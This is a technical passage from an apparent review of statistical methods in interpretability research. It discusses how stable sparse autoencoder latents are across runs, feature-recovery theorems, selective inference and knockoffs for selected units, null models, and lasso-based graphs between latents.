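An L1 penalty can favour one set of axes over the other even without such examples, because the activations for (1, 1) add up to 2 in one run and 1.6 in the other. This may partly explain why L1 autoencoders are more stable. But the penalty favours the axes with the smaller sum whether or not they are the true ones, so different runs could all make the same mistake, as they can with absorption.

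In this example, each direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its counterpart, so the latents would still match at a threshold of 0.7. With more dimensions, the matching can fail completely. In a four-dimensional subspace, two runs can each find four perpendicular directions such that every direction from one run has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction from the other. No latent would then have a match, even though both runs had found the same subspace.

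Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because a random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of the squared length of a random vector. The agreement is more informative for the few most important dimensions.

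Gerasimov and colleagues also showed in a simulation that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 generic features reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. For latents that do, the counterpart of a credible set would be a subspace rather than a list of candidate latents.

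### A dictionary pooled from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the reappearance rates to build a more stable autoencoder. They pooled the directions from several runs, skipping any that had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They then kept the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often and trained the new autoencoder briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

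The resulting autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. On standard benchmarks, it did slightly better at sparse probing (0.673 versus 0.656) and slightly worse on two tests of targeted intervention. An autoencoder built from the directions that reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

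The method resembles stability selection and can split votes in the same way. If each run represents the same subspace with different axes, each direction gets a low reappearance rate, and the pool may leave out all of them even though every run recovered the subspace. During the brief training, some latents in the new autoencoder moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

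### New seeds and new data

Gerasimov and colleagues gave every run the same activations in the same order, so a high reappearance rate means that a latent hardly depends on the random initial weights. A chance pattern in the training text could still produce the same latent in all 96 runs. The reappearance rate is therefore different from a selection frequency, and the error bound of stability selection does not apply to runs that differ only in their seed.

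More data also helps autoencoders differently from how it helps the lasso. In a lasso with fixed variables and a unique solution, the selected set varies only because the sample does, whereas an autoencoder can have many almost equally good dictionaries for the same data. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable units levelled off at about 8% instead of falling to zero.

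In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, the share of BatchTopK latents that matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% and then 29% as the training data increased. For an L1 autoencoder, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents have stopped changing.

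These figures may overstate how well runs with different starting weights would agree, because these runs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both runs, which would almost never happen by chance.

Training on different texts is a harder test. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excludes it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median match was 1% and the maximum 15%. Some of the collections share texts, which probably raises the higher figures. Even so, a substantial part of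 each dictionary does not depend on the particular texts.

### What the recovery theorems assume

Whether training can find the true directions depends on how the features occur in the data. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 give conditions under which it can, or under which two runs must at least find the same directions.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a simple autoencoder recovers every feature in the limit where at most one is present at a time. When several are present, it can fail. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the three directions add to zero, so lowering every strength by 0.3 leaves the activation vector unchanged. But a non-negative lasso with a tiny penalty would return 0.4,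 0.2 and 0, so the single encoder pass loses the second feature even though it was still recoverable.

The theorem also assumes that no two directions have a positive cosine similarity. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, which is 1,536 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 latents, so the theorem can't explain why so many of them were stable.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) allow several features per input and more features than dimensions. Their training method, bias adaptation, raises or lowers each latent's bias until the latent is active about as often as intended. They prove that a simplified version recovers all the features if each input contains only a few, the features are not too weak, their directions are random, and no feature accompanies another too often. With n features, the share of one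 feature's inputs that also contain another must be well below 1/√n. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery collapsed as this share approached 1/16, as the theory predicts.

For 65,536 features the limit would be 0.4%, and the pairs of features that cause absorption far exceed it.

Chen and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, using autoencoders with about 66,000 latents and three seeds. This version's latents were more consistent than TopK's, but an L1 autoencoder's were more consistent still in three of four comparisons. These covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (roughly 200 or 33), ranked by strength or distinctiveness of activation, so they are weak evidence about a typical latent.

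**Approximate isometry.** Nelson and colleagues' theorem concerns two autoencoders that both reconstruct the data well, and it does not require a true dictionary. For any two inputs, the latents active on either must have nearly perpendicular directions, and the latents must occur in varied enough combinations. Under these conditions, the two runs have nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign, and the difference vanishes as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

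While formalising the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, Nelson and colleagues found that one assumption was too weak. They had required only a single varied batch of activations for each set of active latents. They now require the activations to fill a region of positive volume, and the theorem holds with this change.

They tested the idea by changing the autoencoder in three cumulative steps. The table shows their results for Pythia-160M.

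| Design | Squared error | Average cosine of matched directions | Jaccard similarity of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty for overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Encoder with five steps | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Allowing negative activations helped a lot. The penalty made the active directions more nearly perpendicular, as the theorem requires, but the runs then agreed less about which latents were active, except on an image model, where they agreed more. The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the worst agreement, although on synthetic data it had made the runs almost identical. These results don't contradict the theorem, since all the errors are far from zero, but the theorem does not yet predict which design will be most stable on real activations. Nelson and colleagues suspect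 that the remaining obstacle is mainly optimisation.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the classical condition that no two codes with at most k active latents produce the same vector. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently rich dataset exactly, they must be the same apart from order and scale. The theorem's dataset contains k times the square of the number of possible sets of k latents. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ examples. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a realistic amount of data.

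Their simulation had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. The average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. In so few dimensions, random directions would score roughly 0.6 when optimally matched to the true ones, so the standard autoencoder may have learned almost nothing about the true features. This also makes the simulation a poor guide to real models, where L1 autoencoders have been more stable than TopK.

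### Whether latents are canonical units

Song and colleagues want researchers to treat consistency between runs as an essential test of an autoencoder. If the latents change between runs, researchers have to interpret them again each time, and others may be unable to reproduce their findings. Methods that change a model's behaviour through particular latents also assume that those latents are well defined. Song and colleagues argue that consistency is achievable, and report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched TopK directions on real language-model activations.

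An average of 0.80 is possible even if many latents fail to reappear, for example if 60% match at 0.98 and the other 40% at 0.53. A reappearance rate for each latent is more useful to someone who wants to rely on a particular one.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that latents are not the basic units of a model's representation. Song and colleagues define canonical units as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the paper showed that latents depend on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose add that a second autoencoder can break latents down into more specific ones. They also list the paper among the studies that found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds, so its argument does not depend on disagreement between runs.

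The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. A method could learn the same 16,384 latents in every training run, yet learn a different set when the dictionary has 32,768. Song and colleagues accept that consistency is only a prerequisite for canonical units. Paulo and Belrose side with the sceptics and regard a dictionary as a useful but not necessarily unique way to divide up activation space.

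Peng and colleagues offer the strongest evidence against the sceptics. They prove that if every activation is exactly a sparse sum of fixed directions, and the features occur in all combinations, then any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many latents for some activations. They also show that a dictionary with too few latents should still recover the most common features, provided the number of active latents is right and no two features always occur together. Larger dictionaries should keep those features and add rarer ones.

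Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. More common latents were more likely to persist. As the theory predicts, some general latents disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. These latents did not disappear when the researchers allowed more latents to be active.

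This is good evidence that many latents do not depend on the size of the dictionary. But only about 2,900 latents persist, roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, which is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that most of a large dictionary changes with the seed. The evidence for canonical units is therefore much stronger for common features than for the rare ones that researchers train large dictionaries to find.

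## Null models and error rates for selected units

A latent can reappear in every training run and still be unrelated to the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Researchers usually connect units with a behaviour by searching thousands of candidates for the ones that best predict a label. This search makes chance associations look significant, so an ordinary p-value for a selected unit is very weak evidence of a real association. Statisticians have several ways to correct for the search, and a few interpretability researchers have begun to use them.

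### The best of 1,000 noise variables

Suppose we have 100 samples of an outcome and 1,000 variables, all of them noise, and we keep the variable that correlates most strongly with the outcome. Its correlation will typically be about 0.33 in absolute value, with a p-value of about 0.0007. That p-value is wrong because it assumes we chose the variable in advance, when we actually chose it for its large correlation. In 63% of such datasets, the best variable has a p-value below 0.001.

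The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of variables tested, which gives an unremarkable 0.7. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration of what happens without such a correction. Neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that "predicted" social emotions.

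Correcting the lasso is harder because a coefficient measures a variable's effect after adjusting for the other variables in the model, so its meaning changes when different variables are selected. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) counts one possible coefficient for every variable in every model that contains it, which gives 5,120 coefficients for ten variables.

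### Splitting, conditioning and debiasing

**Sample splitting** uses one half of the data to select variables and the other half to test them. In the noise example, the variable selected on the first half has a p-value below 0.05 on the second half only 5% of the time. The drawback is that both steps have less data.

Lee and colleagues' method, **selective inference**, uses all the data both to select variables and to test them. It compares the observed result only with datasets on which the lasso would have selected the same variables with the same signs. The lasso's rules for inner products express this condition as linear inequalities in y. Given these inequalities, the least-squares estimate of a selected coefficient follows a truncated normal distribution.

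With orthonormal variables, noise with standard deviation 1, and λ = 3, the lasso gives a variable a positive coefficient only if its least-squares coefficient exceeds 3. If the least-squares coefficient is 3.2, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.0007. But about 51% of noise variables with least-squares coefficients above 3 also have coefficients above 3.2, so the p-value corrected for selection is 0.51. A least-squares coefficient of 5 would still be convincing, with a corrected p-value of 0.0002.

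A 95% interval built this way contains its target in at least 95% of the datasets that lead to the same selected model. The basic version assumes Gaussian noise of known size and a λ fixed in advance.

Like sample splitting, this method targets the coefficient in the *selected* model. In Zhao and Yu's three-variable example, the lasso at λ = 1 selects X₂ and the irrelevant X₃. In a regression on those two variables, X₃ has a coefficient of 2.4 because it stands in for the missing X₁. Either method would correctly find that X₃ matters in this model, although its coefficient in the true model is zero.

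**The debiased lasso** targets the coefficients of the true model instead. *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression* (2013) starts from the lasso solution b and adds back what the penalty removed. With columns of length one, the estimate is

b + M Xᵀ(y − Xb)

where M is an approximate inverse of the correlation matrix XᵀX. For orthonormal variables, M is the identity. The lasso coefficients 2.5, 0.5 and 0 from the first worked example then return to 3, 1 and 0.4. Every variable gets an interval and a p-value, whether or not the lasso selected it, so the analyst still has to correct for the number of tests.

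*Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026), a review and replication, notes that these intervals reach their stated coverage only as the sample grows. They also require the linear model to be correct and its coefficients to be sparse, which is doubtful for a label predicted from neurons. Intervals are also wider for near copies, about 3.2 times as wide for two variables that correlate at 0.95 as for uncorrelated ones. *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2011) finds that the possible bias is largest when two variables are identical.

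### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate, which is the average false discovery proportion over repeated datasets. The method gives every variable a fake copy that has no effect on the outcome, then checks how often the copies rank above the originals. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) sets out three steps.

1. **Build the fakes.** Let C = XᵀX be the correlation matrix of the variables. The table of knockoffs, X̃, must satisfy X̃ᵀX̃ = C and XᵀX̃ = C − S, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries sⱼ. So the knockoffs correlate with one another exactly as the originals do, and the knockoff of variable j has the same correlation with every other variable as variable j has. Its correlation with variable j itself is 1 − sⱼ. With at least twice as many samples as variables, this formula works:

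   X̃ = X(I − C⁻¹S) + UL

The columns of U are orthonormal and orthogonal to every column of X, and L satisfies LᵀL = 2S − SC⁻¹S.

2. **Let each variable compete with its knockoff.** Run the lasso on all 2p columns and record the λ at which each one first enters the path. The score Wⱼ is the larger of the two values for variable j and its knockoff. It is positive if the variable entered first and negative if the knockoff did.

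3. **Set the threshold.** For a target rate q, find the smallest t for which

   (1 + number of variables with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

   and select every variable with Wⱼ ≥ t. If no t qualifies, select nothing.

The threshold works because an irrelevant variable and its knockoff are interchangeable, so the variable's score Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many irrelevant variables have large positive ones. If 30 variables score above t and 2 score below −t, the estimated share of false selections is (2 + 1)/30, which just meets a target of 10%.

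Unlike a shuffled copy, a knockoff keeps the original column's correlations with the relevant variables. In Zhao and Yu's example, X₃ would score higher than a shuffled copy nearly every time, but it scores higher than its knockoff only half the time, because the knockoff correlates with X₁ and X₂ just as strongly as X₃ does. The knockoff method therefore does not require the irrepresentable condition.

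Barber and Candès prove that the false discovery rate is at most q for any sample size, coefficients and noise level, provided the model is linear with Gaussian noise and there are more samples than variables. Without the 1 in the numerator, they control only a slightly weaker quantity. The rule cannot return a very short list. With q = 0.1, it selects either no variables or at least ten, so it could not have returned the groups of four to eight neurons that Cavus and colleagues found on some of their question sets.

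### What knockoffs demand of near copies

A relevant variable can score higher than its knockoff only if the two differ, so the analyst wants sⱼ to be large. But the knockoffs exist only if 2C − S has no negative eigenvalues. For two variables with correlation ρ and equal values of s, this means s ≤ 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.95, s is at most 0.1, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original. If the variables are exact copies, s is zero and each knockoff is identical to its original.

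In the earlier example, neuron A has a coefficient of 0.3, the noise has standard deviation 1, and there are 400 samples. If A had no near copies, its knockoff could be uncorrelated with it, and A would almost always have a larger inner product with the outcome than the knockoff. With one near copy that has a correlation of 0.95 with A, the knockoff has the larger inner product about 9% of the time. The error guarantee still holds, but the method finds fewer of the relevant variables.

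The basic construction would also need about 700,000 samples for the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, which work with fewer samples than variables and with any relationship between the variables and the outcome. However, the analyst must know the joint distribution of the variables.

### Knockoffs on sparse autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs to select latents in a Pythia-70M autoencoder that predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Of the 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and fitted an L1 logistic regression to them and their knockoffs on 4,096 sentences. Each latent's score was the absolute value of its coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient. At a target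 false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents, and these knockoffs imitate them poorly. Latent activations are never negative and are often zero; one selected latent was active on only 5% of inputs. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, which produces negative values and almost never an exact zero. A latent and its knockoff are therefore not interchangeable, and the actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%.

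Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. The selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, but selecting the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data. Knockoffs are generated randomly, so another draw could select different latents, and Enkhbayar used only one seed.

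Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents carry no signal about sentiment. A latent can miss the selection threshold and still carry signal, although the signs of the scores suggest a similar figure. If irrelevant latents do worse than their knockoffs half the time, the 180 latents without a positive score suggest that up to about 360, or 70%, are irrelevant. Enkhbayar also calls latents with strongly negative scores misleading, but irrelevant variables are expected to produce negative scores by chance.

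The test compares each latent only with the other 511, so a selected latent may be a proxy for one that the initial filter removed. The 2026 paper *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* uses networks to select input variables and does not test the networks' own units.

### Testing a tree of units

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* controls the stricter familywise error rate, the probability of making even one false selection. It uses one sample to group a layer's units into a tree of clusters. On a separate sample, it tests the whole layer first, then the branches of any cluster that passes.

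Each test regresses both the outcome and the cluster's units on the rest of the layer, then checks whether the outcome's residuals are correlated with the units' residuals. The procedure multiplies a cluster's p-value by the number of units in the layer divided by the number in the cluster, so the correction is the full Bonferroni correction for a single unit and becomes milder as clusters get larger.

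In simulations where irrelevant units correlated with relevant ones, testing each unit's own association with the outcome made at least one false selection in nearly every run. Testing with the tree kept the share of runs with a false selection near the 5% target. When two relevant units detected patterns with a correlation of 0.9, testing with the tree found the pair, or one of its members, in almost every case at every sample size. Testing each unit given all the others was this reliable only with at least 2,000 samples.

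The researchers then applied the procedure to a network that predicts how accessible zebrafish DNA is in 12 cell types. It selected 112 of 352 units, with at most a 2.5% chance of any false selection. Several first-layer units matched known regulatory patterns for the right cell types, which is an independent check. The test data were the stretches of DNA that differed most between cell types, so the guarantee applies only to such stretches.

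### Fresh text and dependent tokens

Sample splitting is much easier with a language model than in a clinical study, because a researcher can select units on one set of texts and then run the model on new ones, rather than split a fixed group of patients in half. Labels may still be hard to obtain. Gao and colleagues, for example, needed ten answers to every question to label hallucinations.

A unit's activations on tokens from the same document can be correlated, so more tokens do not always mean more independent samples. Suppose a label applies to whole documents, and the activations on any two tokens from one document have a correlation of 0.1. Then 100 documents of 500 tokens each contain about as much information as 980 independent tokens, not 50,000. A test that ignores this correlation uses a standard error about seven times too small. Researchers should therefore assign each document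 entirely to one half of a data split, and shuffle document labels instead of token labels.

Fresh text does not rule out a near copy either, because the copy's association with the label is real.

### What each null model tests

A null model is a comparison in which the claimed finding should be absent. Common null models remove different things, so passing one may not be evidence that a finding would pass another.

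| Null model | What it tests | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | Whether a search through noise could find units this predictive | Selecting a near copy of the unit that matters |
| Random units, equal in number | Whether the selected units do better than typical units | Overlooking another selected set that would do as well |
| Control task with arbitrary labels | Whether the probe could have memorised its answers | Assuming that the network uses the information |
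| Randomly initialised network | Whether training added anything to the input and architecture | Treating one of several interchangeable units as unique |
| Autoencoder with random parts | Whether a score depends on learned directions or activation patterns | Accepting learned latents that merge several features |

A permutation test must repeat the whole selection on each set of shuffled labels. In the noise example, repeating the search would typically find another variable with a correlation near 0.33, which shows that the original result is ordinary. Shuffling the labels but keeping the chosen variable fixed would again give the misleading p-value of about 0.0007.

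Random units were not chosen by any search, so units correlated with the selected ones are a stricter control. Even random units can perform as well as a selected set when the signal is widespread, as random genes did in breast cancer.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe is powerful enough to memorise its answers. They studied probes that predict properties such as a word's part of speech. For the control, they gave each distinct word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe predicts these labels almost as well as the real ones, it may be memorising words, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about how the network represents grammar.

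None of these nulls can establish that a group of units is the only one responsible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Zeroing either node leaves a working circuit through the other. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly and are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit cannot decide between them. Setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which reveals that the full system contains both paths. Finding the right intervention is much harder in a large network, where redundant paths may operate only in some contexts.

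### Networks with random weights

The same paper turns the random-network null into a formal test. It applies an interpretability method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised copies of the model, the smallest possible p-value is just under 0.01. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the randomised copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Probes can do well on random layers because words such as "awful" reveal sentiment, and those layers still pass on a good deal of information about which words are present.

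Another experiment predicted the locations of places from a small language model's activations. The random copies kept the model's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and these alone explained about 45% of the variance. In the final layers, the trained model's activations still predicted location clearly better than the copies' did, so in this case training had added information beyond what was in the embeddings.

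Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this null on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens really activated them. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small ones. When the researchers replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise for every token, the scores fell almost to chance.

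Latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it can get a high description score even in a network that has learned nothing.

Other measures separate the networks better. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes on Pythia-1B's activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% accurate for a random one. Autoencoders for the trained model also did significantly better on most measures, though the random model scored higher on a test of targeted intervention.

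### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another did the same for the encoder directions. A third trained each decoder direction but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

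The third baseline came close to ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the autoencoders, and its explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85. It did as well or better on a test of changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. But this baseline is far from random, because its directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated feature.

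The fully fixed baselines did worse on most measures. With random decoder directions, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for the trained autoencoder. But in one comparison, the best single latent for a concept gave 70% accuracy whether the directions were random or learned. As in the noise example, a search over many candidates, here 73,728 latents, can find a useful one even when the directions are random.

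Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly, using synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions; one of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. The test was severe, since by Wainwright's formula even a lasso given the true dictionary could reliably identify only about five active features in 100 dimensions.

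### Prediction sets for a neuron's description

Finding the right neuron still leaves open what it responds to. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a selection problem too, with a fixed list of concepts as the candidates. An identification method scores how well each concept matches the neuron's activations on a set of images, then picks the best. Their procedure reports a set of concepts instead:

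1. Draw 100 bootstrap datasets from the images, with replacement.
2. Run the identification method on each and record the concept it picks.
3. Add concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 picks.

A set of concepts that accounts for 95% of the picks does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing the right one. Yan and colleagues derive a separate coverage guarantee from p, an upper limit on the chance that a single run picks the wrong concept. They assume that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other concept's by a margin Δ.

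The number of images needed depends heavily on the margin Δ. With a list of 1,000 concepts and accuracy as the measure of similarity, bringing p down to 1% takes about 2,400 images if Δ is 0.1, but about 244,000 if Δ is 0.01. The margin could easily be that small for near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy", and an analyst does not know Δ in advance.

The guarantee also needs correcting, because the paper prints its formula in two forms that swap p and 1 − p. The version in the main text gives the probability of fewer than K − k errors in K runs, where k is the number of picks the set accounts for. With K = 100, k = 95 and p = 1%, the main-text version gives 99.7% and the appendix version gives almost zero.

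Both versions treat the runs as independent, but all the bootstrap datasets come from the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, most runs may make the same mistake. The proof does not rule out the extreme case where all the runs succeed or fail together. A 1% error rate would then give 99% coverage, which in this example is slightly below the stated 99.7%.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to two identification methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier. NetDissect gave more stable and concrete concepts, while CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and abstract ones. The sets are a useful reason not to trust a single label, just as a credible set is a reason not to trust a single gene. But the guarantee concerns the best concept on the list, which may still describe the neuron badly.

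## Lasso regressions between sparse autoencoder units

Besides labels and texts' activation vectors, a lasso can predict one latent's activation from those of other latents. Researchers have begun to do this to map which latents depend on which, using a method that statisticians developed for drawing graphs of correlated variables. Others use the lasso to predict measurements of the human brain from latents.

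### Neighbourhood selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the method, neighbourhood selection, in 2006. It turns p variables into a graph by running p lassos, each with one variable as the outcome and all the rest as candidate predictors. An edge joins two variables if the coefficient between them is not zero. Each pair has two coefficients, one from each variable's regression, and one may be zero when the other is not, so the analyst has to decide whether an edge requires both to be nonzero or only one.

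*A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) describes an edge between two variables as dependence that the remaining variables do not mediate. Suppose A influences B and B influences C, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step. A and C have a correlation of 0.64, but no edge joins them, because A helps to predict C only through B. A missing edge means the two variables are independent given all the others if the variables are Gaussian, but otherwise it rules out only a linear relationship.

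An edge has no direction, and it doesn't have to mean that either variable influences the other. If A and B are independent causes of C, a regression of A on B and C gives B a non-zero coefficient, because for a given value of C, a larger B means that A was probably smaller. The graph therefore joins A and B, although their only connection is a shared effect.

Each of the p regressions needs its own version of the irrepresentable condition, and the penalty that predicts best selects too many neighbours. Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead derive a penalty that limits the chance of joining two unconnected groups of variables. With 1,000 variables, 600 samples and a 5% limit on that chance, λ is about 0.22 when the columns have length one. In a simulation of that size, the method found 1,109 of the 1,747 true edges and added 2 false ones. But this guarantee does not cover false edges within a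 connected group, and the simulation had no missing variables.

### False edges from a missing cause

Suppose ten variables each have a correlation of 0.8 with a common cause and are otherwise unrelated. If the table includes the cause, the correct graph has ten edges, one from the cause to each variable. If the cause is missing, every pair of variables still has a correlation of 0.64. Regressing any one of the ten on the other nine then gives each of the nine a coefficient of 0.64/(1 + 8 × 0.64), or about 0.10, so the graph gains 45 false edges, one between each pair. *Incomplete graphical model inference via latent tree aggregation* (2017) describes this as marrying the children of the hidden variable.

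Increasing the penalty λ is a poor way to remove the false edges because it can remove true edges first. With unlimited data, the false edges have lasso coefficients of (0.64 − λ)/6.12, so they remain until λ reaches 0.64. A true edge between two otherwise isolated variables with a correlation of 0.3 disappears at λ = 0.3, even though its unpenalized coefficient is much larger than those of the false edges.

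Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, give a better way to handle missing variables. The non-zero entries of the inverse correlation matrix mark the edges. This inverse equals a sparse matrix minus a second matrix that carries the effect of the missing variables and has low rank if there are few of them. Their method estimates both matrices at once, with a separate penalty on each. It can separate them if every measured variable has few direct neighbours and every missing variable affects many measured ones.

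Missing causes are likely in a language model. The fact that a text is a legal contract might activate dozens of latents, but the dictionary may have no latent for "legal contract", or absorption may have switched that latent off. None of the studies of latents below uses the sparse-plus-low-rank method.

### Graphs within one layer

In one exploratory experiment, a researcher ran neighbourhood selection on the roughly 131,000 latents of one layer of Gemma 2 27B. The researcher first limited each latent's candidate neighbours to those most correlated with it, then drew an edge between two latents only if each was selected in the other's regression. The researcher repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of text, each with a control in which every latent's activations were shuffled separately.

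About 57,000 edges appeared in at least 2 of the 30 samples, compared with about 2,000 in the controls, so chance would explain around 3.5% of them. Only 302 edges appeared in all 30. Many of these seemed to join duplicates, or latents with very similar directions. Others linked latents in small grammatical groups, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be".

The researcher presents this as a proof of concept and notes that latent activations are not Gaussian, the graph depends on the preliminary filter, and all the samples came from the same collection of text. Shuffling activations, like shuffling labels, also cannot reveal that an association is indirect, so if the lasso wrongly joins A to C in the chain above, that edge will still beat the control.

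Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to give such edges a direction. They regressed the 64 most often active latents in one layer of GPT-2 Medium on one another, with an L1 penalty and a penalty on loops. This gave 226 to 260 directed edges for each of three reasoning datasets.

It is hard to see what the arrows could mean, because the encoder computes all the latents of a layer from the same activation, so none of them can influence another. An arrow between two latents with correlation ρ reduces the squared error by ρ² times the variance of the latent it points to. Apart from the effect of the penalties, the arrow will therefore point to whichever latent varies more.

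The paper's evidence of causation is also inconclusive. Meherab and colleagues set a latent to zero in the fitted regression, not in the language model itself, and calculate the change in the latents it points to. Latents with many outgoing arrows scored 5.65 on this test and random latents about 1, but many of the random latents had no outgoing arrows, which made their effect zero by construction.

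### CircuitLasso

Regressing later layers on earlier ones sets the direction of each edge without relying on the data, because a transformer computes its layers in a fixed order and a later layer cannot affect an earlier one while the model processes a text. This order also prevents the false edges that come from conditioning on a shared effect, since the regression for a component never includes anything computed after it.

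Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use this in a method called CircuitLasso. Its aim is to find circuits, which are the sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. It minimises

‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁

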